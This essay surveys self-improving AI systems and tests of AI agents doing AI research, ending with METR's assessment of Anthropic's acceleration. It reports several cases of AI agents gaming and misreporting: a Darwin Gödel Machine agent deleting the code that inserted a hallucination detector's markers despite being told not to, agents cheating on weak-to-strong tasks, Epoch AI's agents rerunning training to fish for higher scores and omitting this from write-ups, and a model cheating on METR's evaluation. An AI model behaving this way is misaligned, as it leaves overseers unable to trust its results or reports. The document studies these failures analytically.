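Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced proofs with tests. Their program is a coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold written in Python. At the start, the scaffold has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The agent can edit its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps. It can't change the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the outer program that selects and tests new versions.

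The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent has to edit a project's code, and automatic tests then check whether it solved the problem. Editing its own scaffold is also a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a better score would be better at improving itself.

Each round has four steps:

1. The outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
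2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's tests and suggests a feature to add.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on 10 tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more tasks, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.

An agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to s/(1+n), where n is the number of its working offspring and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with its score. With the experiment's settings, an agent that solves half of the tasks and has nine offspring is about as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth of them and has none. This keeps weak but unexplored agents in use, which helped produce the best agent. In that agent's line of descent, the score twice fell below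 the parent's, in rounds 4 and 56, before rising to a new high.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best SWE-bench agent could view and replace particular lines of a file, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. It scored about the same as the best verified open-source agent built by hand, but lower than the best proprietary agents.

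Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this comparison come from a sample of 50 tasks, which is why the full system's score is higher than 30.7.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
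| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the original agent made every change and so never benefited from its own improvements, but the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. Recursion therefore accounts for about 11 of the 30 points, and ordinary trial and error for the rest. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, because the gap on Polyglot was 10 points and three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of only 2.3. About 51 per cent of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made the changes. These results show improvements building on one another, but not the process speeding up.

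The evidence on whether the improvements carry over to other models is mixed. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot, where the tests used OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only about one point on either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of general improvement, but the one-point gain suggests that the Polyglot agent had mostly adapted to o3-mini.

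The researchers stopped the run after 80 rounds, and they don't know whether more would have helped. The frozen model limits progress in any case, since improvements to the scaffold alone probably run out. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that newer models do well on these benchmarks with simpler scaffolds, so some features their system discovered may no longer be needed.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems that make more of the process editable or choose parent agents differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects agents by how well their descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may produce excellent offspring. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools during a task. Hyperagents can also change the procedure they use to propose changes.

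### How the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its score

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input got very long, the model sometimes made up a test run with passing results, without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold insert special markers into its log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, it was imitating a tool's output. An agent scored up to 2 points for using its tools and not imitating their output.

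One agent scored 1.67 by finding and removing invented tool results. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the detector's markers, although it had been instructed not to change the markers. The detector then had nothing to look for, but the model could still invent test results.

The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents during self-modification, and found that gaming was more common when the code was visible. Hiding it did not fully prevent gaming, because the detector relied on logs that the agent's own scaffold produced. This could have happened without any intention to deceive. The system tries many changes and records which ones score well, so a change that breaks the measurement can look like an excellent one.

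### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs. A user provides a working program, marks the sections that AlphaEvolve may edit and supplies a function that scores the result. The system draws earlier versions from a database and shows them to Google's Gemini models, which propose edits (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then runs each edited program and stores it in the database with its score. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve can also develop some of the instructions it gives these models, but it doesn't change their weights.

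One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a small, heavily used program) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The matrices are too large for a chip to handle at once, so the kernel divides them into blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for better rules for choosing the block sizes and timed each candidate on Google's chips. The rules affected only how the kernel divided the work, so a candidate couldn't gain speed by producing wrong answers. The researchers also held out half of the matrix sizes from the search to check that the rules worked on those too.

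The new rules made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved more than that. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent saving equals three or four days of normal progress.

The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say optimising the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of work, though the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the earlier time at weeks, not months. The system also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of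 cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

Some of these gains feed back into the system that produced them. Gemini suggested changes that made Gemini faster to train, and AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger model. Chen and colleagues call this the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development. But each cycle takes as long as developing a new Gemini model, and a 1 per cent saving in training time doesn't make the next model noticeably better at suggesting changes.

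A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far larger than Gemini's, perhaps because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from their own code. The 2026 update gives no new figure for Gemini's total training time.

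AlphaEvolve can make gains only on problems where solutions can be scored automatically. People also have to choose the problem and write the scoring function, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much smaller system called autoresearch. It gives a coding agent one file of code for training a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting unseen text. According to the weblog techntrek (2026), this allows about 100 experiments in a night. The agent is not allowed to edit the code that prepares the data or calculates the score.

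Karpathy applied 20 of the agent's changes to a somewhat larger model, which then trained 11 per cent faster (Fortune, 2026). Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, ran the system overnight on one of his company's models and reported a gain of 19 per cent after 37 experiments.

In *Auto-research*, the newsletter writer adlrocha describes a ten-and-a-half-hour session that improved the prediction score by 2.82 per cent. The biggest single gain came from halving the number of examples the model processed before each weight update. The agent also found that one group of weights lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, an omission that skilled programmers had missed for months.

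Experiments this short favour changes that help early in training, and the results are specific to one machine. Karpathy's test on a larger model suggests that at least some of the changes are more general. The loop isn't recursive, however, because the small model that improves is not the model that runs the experiments. The method could become recursive if a company used its results to train the next research agent. Ord lists Karpathy's work among the minor examples of partly automated AI research.

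### A-Evolve-Training

A-Evolve-Training is the strongest later system in the survey by Chen and colleagues. It took over post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, for a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the training data and methods, started the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human involvement. The resulting model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry.

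Partway through, the system detected that its internal development score had stopped tracking its score on the external leaderboard. Some candidates set internal records without doing any better on the leaderboard. The system then changed its search policy to treat a suspiciously high internal score as evidence against a candidate. The Darwin Gödel Machine's outer program had no way to make this kind of correction when one of its agents disabled the detector.

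A-Evolve-Training could change the weights of a fairly large model, which neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine did. But people set its objective and the range of changes it could try. A high place on a leaderboard also doesn't show that the trained model would be better at running the next round of research.

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which the standard of success is fixed, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it can change. By this definition, AlphaZero, AlphaEvolve and autoresearch are bounded, because people decided what counted as better before the program started. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also bounded, although its creators call it "open-ended". They mean that its archive lets it explore many different designs, not that it can choose its own goals.

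Eurisko came closer to open-ended improvement because its heuristics could affect the values by which the program ranked them. As a result, one heuristic was credited with work that other heuristics had done. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a similar problem when an agent's edits could interfere with that agent's score. Both cases suggest that a system can more easily raise its score without improving when it has control over how it is evaluated.

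Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey study bounded systems. Bounded improvement can still be very useful, but it tends to level off as the system nears the best possible score or learns to exploit weaknesses in the measure. Chen and colleagues suggest that mature self-improving systems might therefore accumulate tested procedures around a model whose basic ability rises much more slowly. This would look more like the steady improvement of a profession's methods than an intelligence explosion. The suggestion fits systems that edit a scaffold better than systems that retrain a model, and companies do both.

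### Why a reliable score matters

Most of the changes that a self-improving system tries are useless or harmful. If the score used to judge them is wrong, each round can keep a mistake that later rounds build on. Chen and colleagues rank scores by reliability and find that the systems with the strongest demonstrated gains tend to use scores that are among the most reliable.

| How the system judges a change | Main weakness | Where it appears |
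|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Covers few of the changes that matter in practice | Gödel machine |
| Running the result, as with tests or timings | A program can pass every test and still be wrong | Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve, autoresearch |
| Another model's opinion | The judge makes mistakes, and a system can learn to exploit them | AI reviews of AI-written research papers |
| The model's own confidence | It may reward the mistakes the model is surest of | Models that train on their own judgements |

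In the Mirror Loop experiment, which Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without an outside check. The new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over the ten rounds, and the models ended up mostly rewording what they had already written. Adding a single verification step in the third round got them making progress again.

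Self-generated training data can cause a similar problem. A model trained repeatedly on its own output gradually loses the rarer kinds of material in the original data, and the quality of its output falls. Developers can prevent this by mixing in real data or by checking the generated material, but Chen and colleagues report that nobody has established how little outside information is enough.

For recursive self-improvement, a reliable score also has to measure how good a system is at improving AI, and coding benchmarks measure only part of that. They can show whether an agent's code works, but not whether the experiment was worth running. Models can't yet be trusted to make that judgment. When researchers gave twelve leading models 1,099 research proposals to assess, the models consistently rated them as sounder than expert reviewers had.

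## Controlled tests of AI systems as AI researchers

Several groups have given AI systems AI research tasks and compared their work with what people achieved. The results differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how much people had decided beforehand, including the goal and how to measure success. In 2026, one model made a training program run about 52 times faster, while another spent six days on a research question and wrote a paper that an expert scored 1 out of 6.

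### Work with a fixed goal

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

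The gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have presumably removed most of it from the code for large models. The result therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its commercial models 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent. Anthropic also doesn't say how far a person would get in a week, so the test is better evidence of how quickly the models have improved than of how far ahead of people they are.

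RE-Bench (2024) compared agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, and PaperBench (2025) tested whether agents could replicate published AI research. Newer models score near the maximum on several benchmarks of this type, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview scores 93.9 per cent on SWE-bench, and part of the remainder may come from faults in the benchmark. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published study and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, the success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

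### Choosing which experiments to run

A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of research taste separately from programming skill. The model under test read a research problem and described an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, and the model then studied the results. Human experts used the same coding agent, so neither side gained an advantage from being better at programming.

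The benchmark's eight tasks cover work such as selecting pretraining data, training language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Each attempt could use one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read the relevant literature first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard for judging the models.

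The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a human expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, although the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including the expert's pay.

A high multiplier would ease the compute bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, because a company could learn more from the same chips. But each TasteVal attempt ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. It doesn't follow that a company could get the same results in the same time with half as many chips.

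The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, measured against the experts', have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. These rates can differ so much because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out. For example, if each doubling of chip time adds one point, a model that stays one point ahead of an expert will reach the expert's final score in half the time. If that score is 10 points, the model will finish only 10 per cent higher. The three-month figure therefore doesn't mean that the quality of AI research is doubling every three months.

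Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for originality by having a model compare 540 final submissions from 18 AI models with the existing literature. It found no new components in any of them, and most of the better submissions combined published methods. The human submissions contained no new components either. Forty hours on one chip probably isn't enough for most people to invent anything, so the test is weak evidence about whether people or AI models would be better at inventing.

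The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. A training run can score higher just because it started from different random numbers. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured this variation and then ignored any smaller gain. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

TasteVal also gives models a fast and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Even so, both models lost roughly half their efficiency, which suggests that a clear score helps a great deal.

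Another way to save chip time is to predict how an experiment will turn out and skip it if the answer is obvious. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the score won't change and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate of progress, they would close 90 per cent of it around October 2030.

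### Choosing the next step in a real project

TasteVal's tasks are artificial, whereas an Anthropic study used real work by the company's own researchers. Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was investigating an open problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment where the researcher had gone off on a detour. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which also had access to how the session ended, judged whether each proposal was better than the researcher's choice.

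There were 129 of these moments. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time.

These percentages are biased in the models' favour, because Anthropic picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. When it ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. We can't combine the two sets of results to work out who makes better decisions overall, because we don't know how common each kind of moment is.

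The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments, but it amounts to only about 17 extra wins. The judge was another Claude model, and it compared proposals, not the results of carrying them out. The study is modest evidence that models' research judgement is improving, and very weak evidence that it has surpassed people's.

### A whole problem with a clear score

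Anthropic has also given agents an entire research problem, weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI system more intelligent than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion.

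Each method's score was the share of the gap between teacher and student that it recovered. Suppose the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, and the student would get 80 per cent if it learned from correct answers. A method that brings the student to 70 per cent has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method recovered 97 per cent of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

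The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight-hour days would have put in about 112. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents could develop new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have partly fitted their methods to the test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics problems and 47 per cent on coding, where it recovered about twice as much as the human-tuned methods. The agents had developed it on neither kind of task, so it must have captured something more general. Their second-best method did well on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

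Transfer to a commercial model was much less successful. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as one that had recovered 78 per cent of the gap, so the best method may still work at that scale. They suspect that their set-up partly caused the failure.

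People made important contributions to the agents' success by choosing a problem that was unusually easy to score and giving each agent a different, rather vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much as the human researchers had. Detailed instructions about how to work made the results worse.

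The agents also looked for ways to cheat. On the mathematics problems, one ignored the teacher and always chose the most common answer because it was usually correct. On the coding problems, one ran the programs to find out which were correct. The researchers noticed these tricks and disqualified the results.

Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. This seems right for a problem where each idea takes few resources to try and a computer can pick out the best ones. A follow-up study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extends the approach to ten faults in AI models that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception and excessive flattery. The agents' best training methods significantly reduced those faults while largely preserving the models' general ability.

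### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI set agents the harder task of matching an advance that people had recently made (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to develop a new method for training language models after pretraining. The agents had no internet access and had never seen the human method.

The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program receives a low score, which gives it little information about what went wrong. The new method also shows the model the error message, then recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each part of the program with that information. It uses these revised probabilities to train the model.

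Neither agent's method came close to matching the human one. Sol's method produced 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for this, the figure was 15 per cent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also exaggerated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one happened to score higher. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but barely mentioned them in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Fable 5.1's failure to check for luck in TasteVal might have been carelessness, but these two agents knew that the reruns would inflate their scores. Agents save much less time if a person has to check every result.

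Two newer models had an advantage, because their training data probably included the human paper. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. So besides lacking good ideas, the agents struggle to make a known idea work well.

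This is only one method, and it sets a high standard because researchers publish the ideas that work, while most human attempts to improve on a strong training method probably fail. A typical researcher with the same chip time might not have matched it either. The agents couldn't reproduce a successful team's work in this test, but the test didn't compare them with an average team.

### Answering an open research question

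In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that has no agreed scoring method. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers, gave each question to an agent and asked the researchers who wrote each paper to review the agent's work. One question was whether changes to a language model's weights could control its personality traits separately. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that analyses tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data have changed.

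An alternative would have been to submit the agents' papers to a conference without revealing who wrote them. Other groups have done this and had a few papers accepted. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted.

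The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for chips. The authors gave the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about this had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The agents' early ideas also resembled the authors' own.

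The agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them when the results were poor. The agent working on personality traits had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

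Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, in case the original set-up was at fault. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes. Unlike Epoch AI's agents, the agents in this study did not seriously misrepresent their final results. They were more likely to abandon a promising claim than to exaggerate it.

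Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. Some leading members of the team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, the reviewers mainly complained about weak evidence and conclusions that didn't follow from it, and bias alone is unlikely to explain those complaints.

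More recent models have also struggled with loosely defined work. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported on a benchmark of 25 research challenges in which agents have 12 hours to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target. The same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

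### Why the results differ

| Test | Best result | What the agent could learn from as it worked | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | 52 times faster | Running time after each change | 4 times faster in four to eight hours |
| TasteVal | 2.3 times as efficient | A score for each submission | Best expert attempt on each task |
| Research decisions | Better choice 64% of the time | Nothing, since it made one proposal | Choices with room for improvement |
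| Weak-to-strong supervision | 97% of the gap | Unlimited scores | 23%, by two people in seven days |
| Inventing a training method | 15% of the human gain | Scores from slow, expensive training runs | A successful published method |
| Open research questions | 2 out of 6 | AI reviews of its drafts | The standard of a leading conference |

The agents did best where they could test many ideas quickly and get a clear score for each, because working fast can then make up for mediocre judgement. With an open question, an agent has to decide for itself whether a poor result means that the idea is wrong or that the experiment was too small, and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues got this wrong.

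Epoch AI's agents could also measure their progress, so a clear score isn't the whole explanation. Their task was harder mainly because they started from a strong existing method and had to produce a real advance. The human result in the weak-to-strong study came from a week of tuning, so an agent could easily beat it and still fail Epoch AI's task.

The models differ as well. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, has a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, which means it was slightly worse than the best experts at choosing experiments even when it could see a score. Opus 5.5 might do better on the same research questions, but nobody has published that test.

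How much these failures matter depends on what AI progress consists of. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which it says its models already do well. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. But the training method in Epoch AI's test was not one of these rare breakthroughs, and the agents still couldn't match it. Anthropic is probably right that AI can speed up much research without inventing anything, but the remaining work may include many small inventions as well as a few large ones.

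### What a test of full automation would need

No existing test covers all the work of AI research. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that go into AI research and development and rated how far current AI can automate each one. An AI system could do most of them very well and still depend on people for the rest, so a test of full automation would have to include all the essential tasks, starting with choosing what to work on.

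It would also need far more computing power. OpenRSI, a project to build larger tests, plans some that use about 20,000 H100-hours per run, roughly 500 times TasteVal's limit. Even these tests give the agent a fixed goal and an automatic score.

The scoring would have to be secure against cheating. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. But the model had cheated so much that METR didn't trust its own measurement of how long a task the model could handle. METR based its judgement partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. The problems would also have to be new each time, since the answer to Epoch AI's task had probably entered the training data of newer models within months.

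A test of recursive self-improvement would have to run for more than one generation. An AI system would build a successor without human help, and both would work on the same unseen research problems with the same resources. If the successor did better, it would build the next system, and researchers would check whether the gains grew or shrank. Zhang and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind by testing whether their coding agent's improvements helped it make further ones. Running the test with a leading model would take several full training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

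## What has been measured inside AI companies

Controlled tests can measure how good AI systems are at research tasks, but not how much faster a company develops better models by using them. Measuring this speedup requires data that only the companies have, such as scores for unreleased models and records of how staff use AI. Anthropic has published some of this data and, in the autumn of 2026, let METR examine much more. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

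### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the fullest evidence so far. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR relied on the company's records of these models and did not try them itself.

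Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. Models can do well on such tasks and still struggle with open research questions, as the rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues showed.

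The main published evidence is a trend in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

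The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make the comparison between companies less reliable.

Part of the difficulty is that outsiders don't know exactly what Anthropic's index contains. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that it has more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, where mathematics drives more of the progress among the best models. Todd thinks this makes Anthropic's index the better one to watch for signs of a feedback loop, but it would also make the index a narrower measure of general ability.

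Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that with released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off leap and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make this less likely because they continue the steeper trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, so part of the increase may be a return to a more normal pace.

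### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration was not caused by faster growth in its training computation. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI raised it to 2 times.

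The 80 per cent figure is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. No experiment can separate the effects of AI and hiring, because no comparable company made the same hires without using AI.

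New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of progress. Three of the four showed an acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these came out in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they alone can't explain a change after October 2025. But they show that one good idea can speed up progress, whether or not AI helped find it.

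In METR's account, AI still mainly helps people. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". This is not yet recursive self-improvement by the stricter definitions.

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

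*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding would be important evidence on the compute bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers can't examine the reasoning.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donations fund METR's work. METR also disclosed its conflicts of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

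In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, as Benzinga (2026) reported, not yet twice as fast. The private version, which METR read, was less certain and slightly less reassuring. It gave a central estimate of just under two times and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Given the uncertainty, 1.97 is practically the same as 2, but a reader of the public report could easily have imagined a much lower figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

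### Code, output and supervision

Anthropic's own figures are larger than METR's because they measure something different, the code merged at the company. In its June 2026 document, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

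The company also sorted coding sessions by difficulty and had another Claude model judge whether each had succeeded without the user correcting the agent. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic estimates that AI does 26 per cent of the company's research work under only high-level supervision. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how each company divides its computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

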